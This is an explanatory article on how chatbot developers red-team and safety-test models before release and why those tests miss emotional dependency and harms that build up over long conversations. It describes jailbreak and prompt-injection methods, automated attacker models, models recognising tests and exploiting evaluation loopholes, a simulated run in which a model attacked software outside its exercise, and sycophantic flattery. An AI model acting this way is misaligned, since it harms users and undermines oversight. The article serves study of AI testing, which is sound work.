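# Red-teaming and safety evaluations of chatbots before release, and why they miss emotional dependency and harms of long conversations

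## What are red-teaming and safety evaluations, and what are they meant to catch?

Red-teaming and safety evaluation are the two main ways chatbot developers look for dangerous behaviour in a language model between training and release. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make the model behave harmfully. A safety evaluation is a prepared, repeatable test that scores the model's responses against a written standard of safe behaviour. Developers often report how they tested a model and what they found in a public document called a system card.

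Red-teaming and safety evaluations developed around people who seek harmful help from a chatbot, such as instructions for making a bomb or breaking into a computer. Most users don't ask for such things. At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Some of these people come to depend on a chatbot and neglect the rest of their lives, or form beliefs over weeks of conversation that can't be traced to any single message. Tests designed around people seeking harmful help were poorly suited to detecting these problems.

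### Where testing sits in the making of a chatbot

A chatbot begins with pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no consistent way of answering people until it goes through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training process. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the engineers adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

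A reward signal is a score for a quality the developer wants. OpenAI's reward signals include scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. These qualities can conflict, and the weight given to each one shapes the finished model. The developer doesn't write the model's character line by line, so it has to test the model to find out what training has produced.

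After a model is tested and released, developers and others track how it behaves in real use and correct the problems they find, which is called post-deployment monitoring. A popular chatbot goes through this sequence many times because its developer keeps updating it. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model, each with new post-training and each aimed at personality and helpfulness. Such an update may change how the model treats a lonely or agitated user even if it adds no dangerous knowledge.

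### Open search and repeated measurement

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), based on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, distinguishes red-teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark is a standard set of test messages for comparing models. It can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of, so it may miss those that come with a model's new abilities. To explore what a criminal could do with a very persuasive model, for example, the Microsoft team wrote a prompt that got a model to adopt a scammer's goal, then connected the model to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software. The resulting prototype could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

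This freedom makes red-teaming laborious and imprecise. A red-teamer who gets one harmful reply does not know which other wordings would produce it, or how often the same prompt would, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Safety evaluations partly make up for this. A developer can send the same messages to last year's model and this year's and learn something from the difference in scores, and repeating the test takes little work.

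Developers can also build new evaluations from the faults that red-teamers find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes a repeatable test that uses a fixed set of hostile prompts, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models.

Such hybrids make it hard to separate red-teaming from evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, leaves red-teaming out of its best-practice document on evaluations, though it acknowledges that testers can automate some of it, such as checks on whether a model refuses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that the organisers of any exercise settle what they are testing, which vulnerability they hope to find, how they will recognise success, and which threat model they are using. A threat model describes how a system could cause harm, and through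 whom.

*Reality Check* (2025), which argues for new ways of studying AI's effects in the world, says that red-teaming can simulate real-world use in a way that static benchmarks cannot. But it can simulate only the users whom the red-teamers think to imitate. For example, a team that sets out to think like a scammer will find what a scammer could do. If a harm has no evaluation of its own and is not in the red team's threat model, the developer is likely to hear of it first from users.

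### From war games to chatbots

Sources differ on where the "red" in "red team" comes from. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace it to Cold War exercises in which some US military personnel played the Soviet side. Computer security later adopted the practice of imitating an enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams on its classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their defences.

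In 2016, hostile users goaded Microsoft's Tay chatbot into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) begin *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* with that episode. They reasoned that human testers are too few and too expensive to foresee every such attack, so they had one language model write half a million opening questions for another. A third model, trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent.

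Perez and colleagues also generated whole dialogues, and found that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. The idea that harm can build up over a conversation therefore dates back to the start of automated red-teaming. In those dialogues, though, they looked for offensive language; elsewhere in the paper they also searched for leaked training data and for groups of people whom the chatbot discussed in offensive ways. They cautioned that if no test question brings out harmful behaviour, this is evidence of low risk only on the kinds of question that the testers tried.

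Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described 38,961 attempts by 324 paid American crowdworkers to follow the instruction to "make the AI behave badly". The models were built by Anthropic, which now makes Claude. At each step, workers saw two possible replies and picked the one they judged more harmful, as the researchers did not define harm. The researchers suggested four exchanges per conversation, and most conversations had one to four.

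Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, typically on five different topics. This is a reasonable way to collect insults, criminal advice and prejudice, but it can't show what happens to a person who talks to the same chatbot every night for months, because nobody in the experiment did that.

The practice spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, most came from cybersecurity or "trust and safety", the industry's name for policing content and conduct on a platform. That summer, over 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the routine that most exercises now follow. Organisers gather critical thinkers,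 give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and use the evidence to repair the model and test later ones. Participants mostly type prompts or have software generate them.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming of AI has narrowed to looking for flaws in a finished model, whereas a military red team was free to question the plan itself. They think this narrower approach overlooks what emerges as models, users and their surroundings interact over time. They base their argument on the history of the method and do not count missed harms. Their description of what red-teaming overlooks fits emotional dependency, which turned up later, fairly well.

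### The harms that developers had in mind

The largest group of harms these tests target is disallowed content, which a company's policies forbid the model to produce. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists categories including hate, threatening harassment, sexual content involving minors, personal data, and advice on violent and non-violent crime. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the industry's lists closely follow those of social media platforms, which had already spent years removing material such as graphic violence, hate speech and terrorist content.

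Because these categories come from social network moderation, where a moderator judges one post at a time, they describe things that a single piece of text can contain. Self-harm is on these lists, but Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, class it as harmful content that a model might generate, alongside hate speech and violence. The categories that Gillespie and colleagues listed in 2024 had no comparable entry for a friendship with a chatbot that becomes harmful, although by September 2026 OpenAI was testing for emotional reliance as a separate category.

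Another group is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. The resulting harm is usually the same disallowed content, so a developer can take a request that the model reliably declines, wrap it in a known jailbreak, and check whether the model still refuses. Models that read web pages and e-mails on a user's behalf face a related attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the page or message for the model to follow.

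Safety evaluations also test for severe misuse, meaning help with biological or chemical weapons and with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI grades these dangers under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of capability. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definite proof that the model could do so and applied the safeguards as a precaution. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

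For this last group, testing before release has had visible effects. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. They also warn that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even so, the developers knew which danger to look for, built tests for it, and changed how they released their products because of the results.

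### How OpenAI reviewed a model in May 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Its explanation, published on 2 May, is one of the more detailed public accounts of how a company reviews models before release.

The list began with offline evaluations, which are tests on stored or simulated conversations. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model. Experienced staff also spent significant time talking to each new model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Their job was to notice what automated tests and user statistics might miss, and they relied on judgement and taste as well as the Model Spec.

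Safety evaluations checked whether the model met the company's safety standard. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, they included tests for "frontier risk", the ability to cause severe harm through cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar means. People inside and outside the company also red-teamed these models, as well as any that came with a risky new product.

When a model looked like an improvement, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of the rest. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures show whether people like a model and how much they use it, but they are not enough to tell whether someone comes back because the chatbot is useful or because he has become dependent on it.

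Some of these reviews were launch-blocking, meaning that the developer intended to hold back the release if the result was bad. Others were tracked, meaning that the developer compared scores from one model to the next without making the release depend on them. OpenAI's safety evaluations were launch-blocking, and the company described them as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Its newer tests for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception served more to track progress. OpenAI had internal research on "emotional reliance", its term for emotional dependency, but had not yet made it part of the deployment process.

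In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch in future, even where it could measure them only roughly. The post is the company's own account of its mistake, and outsiders can't tell from it how often a test had ever blocked a launch. OpenAI also admitted that the tests that could stop a launch were mostly about people with bad intentions, which is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company.

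### A bad request, a bad reply and an adversary

The blocking tests and the list of target harms are based on the same picture of how a chatbot does damage, in which an adversary sends a request that a careful reader could recognise as bad, and the model either helps or declines. The victim is usually a third party outside the conversation.

Developers have good practical reasons to work from this picture. They can write the request in advance, store it, and send it to every new model. A grader can compare the reply with a policy, and red-teamers know what kind of user to play. The picture is also accurate for some harms. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous as soon as they appear, whatever came before them in the chat.

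Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team distinguish adversarial users, who try to break a chatbot's safeguards, from benign users, who trigger harmful content by accident. They consider the accidental case probably worse, even when the content is identical, and complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. Their testers have played people in distress over conversations of several messages, including a user who had lost a loved one and another who spoke of self-harm. When they wrote the paper, they were still developing guidelines for this work with psychologists, sociologists and doctors.

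A chatbot can harm a user slowly without ever giving a reply that someone could later identify as bad, unlike when a benign user stumbles on harmful content. The user asks for nothing forbidden, the replies are friendly and mostly sensible, and a grader who read any one of them would probably let it pass. The user may well give the chatbot good ratings despite being the person it harms.

A test's difficulty depends partly on how many messages it covers. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one message, such as a question about how to build a pipe bomb, and checks that the model declines in its reply. A multi-turn test covers a longer exchange. The tester might ask about the history of mining, then about blasting, then about quantities, and check whether the model detects that the questions are leading toward instructions for making explosives. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models performed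 almost perfectly on its older test set for disallowed content, and the company had introduced a harder set with many turns per conversation.

A multi-turn test can still be short. Most of the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected in 2022 would count as multi-turn, and they ended after at most four exchanges. Someone who talks to a chatbot through the night can send hundreds of messages. Adding turns also doesn't change the threat model, since a multi-turn jailbreak test still involves an attacker.

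Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For example, a woman describes her plan to put her savings into a café on a street with no foot traffic, and the chatbot calls the plan visionary. Even a single-turn test can catch this, because the fault shows in one reply, but only if someone has written a test for it.

Emotional dependency is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It is harder for developers to see. For example, a man who has lost his job might talk to a chatbot every evening, find it easier company than his family, and after some months stop answering his brother's calls. The unanswered calls are the best evidence of harm, but they aren't in the transcript unless he mentions them. A tester who has only the model's replies must look for indirect signs, such as a reply that encourages the man to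 keep talking when he says he ought to call his brother.

Long-conversation harm builds up over many messages, either within one chat or across several when the chatbot's memory carries information from earlier chats into later ones. For example, a user asks whether a pattern he noticed in the prime numbers is new, and the chatbot calls it interesting. Three hundred messages later, he believes he has made a discovery that governments would want to suppress. No reply went much further than the one before it, so a tester who read any single reply might find only a little too much enthusiasm.

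These problems overlap. Flattery can make a chatbot more pleasant to depend on, and it can strengthen a false belief a little with each message. Developers have been slower to build tests for dependency than for flattery. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported scores for sycophancy but said that emotional dependency was particularly hard to measure, partly because cases appeared to be rare, and that it was still working towards reliable benchmarks. By September 2026, the GPT-6 Astra card listed tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user (a language model playing a person) has an extended conversation with the model.

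## How are the tests carried out?

To report that a model is, say, 97 per cent safe on some kind of request, a developer has to make choices that affect what the number means. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, illustrates most of these choices for both safety evaluations and red-teaming.

### Running a safety evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model helps people who are planning violence. The developer first writes a policy that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. An explanation of how mines use explosives might be acceptable, while a recipe for a home-made bomb is not. The policy also has to cover less clear cases, such as a novelist who asks how a character would build a bomb.

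Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers seldom state such criteria clearly. They examined 160 prompts that an earlier study presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of ten prompts about political activity, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The earlier study reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering a harmless question is not a safety failure.

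Once the developer has a policy, it collects test prompts, which it can write by hand, generate as variations with a language model, or draw from real conversations. OpenAI's main set for Astra, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use of its products. OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally, so it warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. A model that fails on a tenth of them might fail in a much smaller share of ordinary conversations.

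The model then writes a reply to each prompt. Since replies vary from one run to the next, the developer has to fix the settings and decide how many replies to collect. OpenAI runs most of these tests without the product's safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful output, because it wants the model to meet the standard on its own. But it kept the protections for teenagers on when it tested how Astra treats users under 18.

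In OpenAI's standard evaluations, a test conversation may contain several messages, but the company grades only the final reply. The earlier replies are part of a stored dialogue that the model under test has to continue. Such a test can show how a model responds to a user who is already in trouble, but not whether the same model would have led the user there, because it took no part in the earlier conversation. In its newer tests with simulated users, OpenAI checks every reply.

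A large evaluation produces more replies than people can read, so developers usually have a judge model grade them. The judge is a language model that receives the conversation and grading instructions and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". To check the judge, people label a sample of the replies without seeing its verdicts, and the developer counts how often their labels match the judge's.

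The developer can now compute the rate of safe replies, which is 85 per cent if the model replied safely to 340 of 400 prompts. Another 400 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different result, so the developer should also report a confidence interval. A common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. Here it gives 85 per cent plus or minus 3.5 points. With 100 prompts, the margin would be twice as wide.

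The last step is to compare the model with its predecessor. OpenAI puts scores for earlier models next to Astra's, but warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and prompts change. The developer also has to check that the new model isn't scoring better only because it refuses more. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, checked this for Astra's biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent.

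Developers can also make mistakes when they run a test. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations nineteen days after publishing the card, because it had configured the evaluations wrongly.

### Errors by judge models

The confidence interval only covers the luck of which prompts ended up in the test. It leaves out the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

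reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate of harmful replies, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags.

The judge's errors can make two equally safe models look different. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, both models give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. For one model, it catches 90 per cent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful replies is 60 per cent. For the other, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, so the reported rate is 46 per cent. Testing more prompts would not remove the difference.

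Some judges err almost entirely in one direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take audio input, human annotators checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 90.8 per cent of them. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 replies the annotators considered safe and missed only 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. The wrong flags were often reactions to a dangerous topic, even though the reply gave no dangerous help.

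A cautious judge like this seems preferable to a lax one, but it measures rare problems poorly. If only 2 per cent of a model's replies were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 15 per cent of replies, most of them harmless.

Judge models have more trouble with some subjects than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess replies to two groups of questions: one on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and one on violence and other plainly harmful subjects. The researchers translated each reply from English into five languages and checked whether each judge gave every version the same verdict.

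They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. One judge, Google's Gemma, scored 0.75 when judging whether replies on the plainly harmful subjects were safe, but 0.29 for the advice. Every other judge whose verdicts varied enough to compute alpha was also less consistent on the advice. Simple percentages hid this problem in another judge, Command-A, which gave matching verdicts on almost 99 per cent of the advice but had an alpha of 0.09, because it gave nearly all the replies the same verdict.

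Part of the gap may arise because most replies on violence were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise. But the judges also differed in what they counted as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, a standard the other judges mostly didn't apply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had asked only whether the response was safe, so each judge had to use its own definition.

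A chatbot's replies to a lonely or agitated user are more like the financial advice than the bomb recipe, because the same warm message can comfort one person and encourage another to withdraw from his friends. Judge models will probably be less consistent on such replies too, although Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test these conversations.

Information from earlier conversations may make grading harder still. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines AI agents (models that carry out tasks) that store past interactions and use them in later replies. In a check of 855 pairs of replies, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 95.5 per cent of the replies written without memory and 86.8 per cent of those written with it. Among the replies written with memory, the judge wrongly marked 112 safe replies as unsafe and missed only two unsafe ones.

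In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of models that reason before they answer, two judge models and three people rated the severity of 80 samples on a five-point scale. The judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. For final answers, a judge and a person gave the same rating 86.7 per cent of the time. This is some evidence for using judge models on that kind of material, but a developer would have to repeat the check on conversations about emotional dependency before using one to test for it.

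### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when capable models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier standard sets for the same categories had become relatively saturated. For Astra, it also dropped two older prompt injection tests and two older cybersecurity tests for this reason. Another test, which measures whether the model follows the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, is now saturated too, as Astra scored 99.99 per cent on it.

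A saturated test still helps check that an old fault hasn't returned, but its high score is hard to interpret. The developer may have solved the problem or trained the model on very similar prompts, or the prompts may have been easy from the start.

OpenAI keeps its tests difficult by building new ones from the failures of existing models. This works well for failures the company can recognise, but a conversation in which a user becomes a little more dependent each evening will be included only if a person or a classifier has already identified it as a failure. Otherwise, the benchmark can get harder every year without ever testing for dependency.

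### Running a red-teaming exercise

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises red-teaming with outside experts. The organisers first choose the threat models, which help determine whom they recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting on its own or seeking power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

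Next, the organisers choose which version of the model to give the testers. An early version without safeguards can reveal what the model can do, but it may behave very differently from the finished product. A later version lets testers look for gaps in the safeguards. Only the released product fully reflects what users will experience, but a red team that waits for it can't warn anyone before the release.

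Testers then receive instructions and access to the model. In an exploratory exercise they may try whatever they like, while a more structured one has subjects and threat models chosen in advance. Some testers use an interface like ChatGPT's, and others use a tool that shows several replies side by side. They record each finding as a prompt and reply, or as a whole conversation, with a category, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. For example, red-teamers who tested GPT-4o's voice mode found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

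Ahmad and colleagues give sample questions for different areas of testing. For violence and self-harm, the question is whether the model refuses to give answers that support violence or enable self-harm. A tester working from that question will ask for something harmful and see whether the model declines.

In automated tests, a language model takes the human tester's place. The developer gives this attacking model a forbidden goal, and it writes a message, reads the reply and tries again. OpenAI also uses one of its attackers, GPT-Red, to train the model under development to resist attacks.

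To test Astra's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI reran known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and had attackers search for new methods. Rerunning the known jailbreaks showed no material decline in the safeguards. The attackers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write programs that exploit security flaws, and OpenAI added protections against them. In much of this internal testing, the red team had an advantage over outside attackers because it could see OpenAI's safeguard policies and the reasoning Astra writes before it answers.

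One part of the automated work took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That doesn't include the computing the attackers used.

OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming firms access to Astra and told them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. The firms had to find jailbreaks that got around the policies and left the model able to do the work, since an attacker has little use for an incompetent model. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met both criteria.

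When testers find a successful attack, the developer can turn it into a regression test, which checks later models for a fault the developer has already fixed.

### A fixed set of attacks

OpenAI's fixed set of hostile prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the percentage of attacks in which each model refused to give unsafe help, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

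| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. But attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, so we would expect an earlier model to score low. If a teacher collects the questions one pupil got wrong and gives them to another, the second pupil will probably do better even if he is no cleverer. OpenAI makes a similar point about the low scores and adds that they do not represent performance on real traffic.

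Another concern is that Astra may have learned to resist only the attackers it faced in training. To test this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. Astra's overall scores were high, so it must have resisted most of those attacks too. But the table gives only one figure for both halves, so it doesn't show whether Astra did somewhat worse against the unfamiliar attacker.

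### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Real attackers can adapt, so OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that change their strategy during a conversation in response to its answers. A judge scores the replies by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request. OpenAI then reports a worst-case score, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

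Requiring a model to withstand every attempt is much stricter than averaging its results. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the model withstands all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 per cent, it has a 99 per cent chance of withstanding one attempt, about a 90 per cent chance of withstanding ten, and about a 37 per cent chance of withstanding a hundred. For a 99 per cent chance of withstanding a hundred, p would have to be about one in 10,000.

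In practice, attempts are not independent. An attacker that learns from each refusal may do better on its fiftieth try than on its first. A model's weaknesses can also be concentrated on a few goals. Suppose that one forbidden goal in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1 per cent, but the model now withstands a hundred attempts on 99 per cent of the goals. Developers therefore can't calculate the worst-case score from the average and have to measure it directly.

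Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers sometimes compare success rates based on very different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89 per cent, against 31 per cent for an older method. The new method had 392 attempts at each goal, while the older one was scored on a single reply. A method with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 per cent of the time.

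In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, as plain requests without a jailbreak. They collected 50 replies to each prompt at a setting that made the model's wording unusually random. For 83 per cent of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. Some of those prompts were harmless, as the researchers had pointed out, but the result shows how much repeating a request can by itself raise the success rate.

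Testers therefore need to report the number of attempts behind a safety score. Gray Swan, a company that checks AI systems for weaknesses, did this when it tested Astra against prompt injection. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 per cent of scenarios with Astra's safeguards on, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers thus already have demanding tests that run over many messages, but OpenAI's jailbreak test still simulates a persistent attacker with a forbidden goal. A lonely user who wants company isn't asking for anything the model should refuse, so even a perfect worst-case score is little evidence that the model is safe for that user.

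### Testing whole products and simulated situations

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's red team imitates real attacks on complete products. Testing the whole product comes closer to what users encounter, including any safeguards or faults that the surrounding software adds. OpenAI runs many of its evaluations on the model alone, which makes it easier to tell whether training has worked.

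The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated situations before its release. In one, Astra had a difficult cybersecurity exercise to solve, its earlier attempts had failed, and somebody appeared to have left the internet connected by accident. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attack software projects outside the exercise. Other language models simulated everything that Astra's actions seemed to affect, so it could do no real damage.

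It did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell about thirtyfold, to 2 of 500 runs. Because the rate depended so heavily on the instructions, neither figure can be taken as the model's general rate. Astra also often considered that the situation might be simulated, which makes both figures harder to interpret.

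AISI's method could help researchers study long conversations, because the tester constructs a situation and watches what the model does without asking for anything harmful. But AISI acknowledged that it had tested for only a small range of undesirable behaviours and might have missed others.

### How good is red-teaming as a method?

The best-known criticism is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, on models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and DeepMind and at the DEF CON conference. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, how to organise it or how to judge whether it has succeeded.

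The choice of testers affected what each exercise found. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, and harder subjects may have gone untested. Selected experts had more time, prioritised different risks and explored them in more detail. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. When language models acted as testers, the classifiers that graded the replies could recognise only the kinds of offence in their training data.

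Feffer and colleagues also found no standard for reporting. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and none published the full cost. Every exercise revealed problems, but none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. The researchers suggest that a company's own staff may have conflicting interests and never recommend withholding a model, while outsiders who might recommend it usually cannot enforce it.

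In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so they don't conclude that it is useless. They object to companies and governments treating a loosely defined activity as an answer to every question about safety, which they say comes close to security theatre.

The Astra card addresses some of these complaints. OpenAI describes what access its outside testers had, gives confidence intervals for its fixed attacks, separates attackers used in training from those held out, and discloses part of the computing cost. It also introduced evaluations of whether a model stays within its authorised limits, and the results can block even the company's own staff from using the model. These are improvements, but they mostly concern attacks and dangerous actions by the model.

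The method as a whole has changed less. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a public model of red-teaming, describes the practice as still lacking a coherent theoretical foundation. It notes broad support for large programmes run by third parties but few attempts to set them up. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, lists unresolved problems that include unclear procedures and limited collaboration between red-teamers, subject experts and users. The limited collaboration matters a good deal for emotional dependency, because a psychologist or a heavy user of a chatbot might notice signs of it that a security specialist would not.

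Feffer and colleagues noted that none of the six exercises had given a large group of ordinary people both open-ended instructions and generous resources. Such a test would probably come closest to showing what happens when people use a chatbot at length, but it would be slow. Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations that examined Astra before its release, had only three days to do so.

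## What did testing miss in GPT-4o?

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, reported an early sign of emotional dependency more than eight months before the flattering update that the company had to withdraw. The card is mostly about the model's new ability to hold a spoken conversation. During red-teaming and tests with internal users, OpenAI noticed people using language that might mean they were forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together."

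### A known risk without a test

OpenAI thought these examples looked harmless, but it took seriously the possibility that a humanlike voice might lead people to treat the model as a person. Users who formed a relationship with it might feel less need for other people, which could help those who are lonely but could also damage healthy relationships. OpenAI added that a model that remembers details about a user would be an attractive product but could also encourage dependence.

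OpenAI called for research on how the effects developed over longer periods and in more varied groups of users, and said it intended to study emotional reliance further. The GPT-4o system card has a table of risks and safeguards, with entries for imitating voices, identifying speakers, reproducing copyrighted material, guessing personal traits from a voice, disallowed content, and erotic or violent speech. The table has no entry for emotional reliance, which OpenAI discussed in a separate part on societal impacts, without a score or a safeguard.

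GPT-4o's unintentional copying of a user's voice also came up during testing, and OpenAI treated it very differently. It built a program, called a classifier, that checks whether the model is speaking in an approved voice and ends the conversation if it isn't. In the company's tests in English, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and only about 4 per cent of its alarms were false. Writing a program to compare a voice with a recording is much easier than writing one to decide what "This is our last day together" means, since a tester might say it as a joke at the end of the exercise.

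More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries red-teamed GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. The first ten held only single-turn conversations, but later groups had longer ones, and the last group used the iPhone app much as a customer would. They also examined the tendency to treat the model as human. But OpenAI had asked them to explore the model's capabilities and stress-test its safeguards, and the system card describes no follow-up with the people who had seemed attached to the model.

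When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's political opinions, it studied more than 3,800 participants and surveyed them again a week later. Persuasion was one of four categories in the company's Preparedness Framework at the time, and OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above "medium" in any of them after safeguards. Emotional reliance was not a category, so no result on it could have stopped the release under that rule. A study of dependency would have needed more than a week, but the persuasion research shows that OpenAI knew how to run studies with human participants.

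OpenAI kept its promise to do more research. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT conversations, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. OpenAI called the work a first step and did not commit to using the classifiers in practice. A month later, its review of the next GPT-4o update still did not include research on emotional reliance.

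### The April 2025 update, day by day

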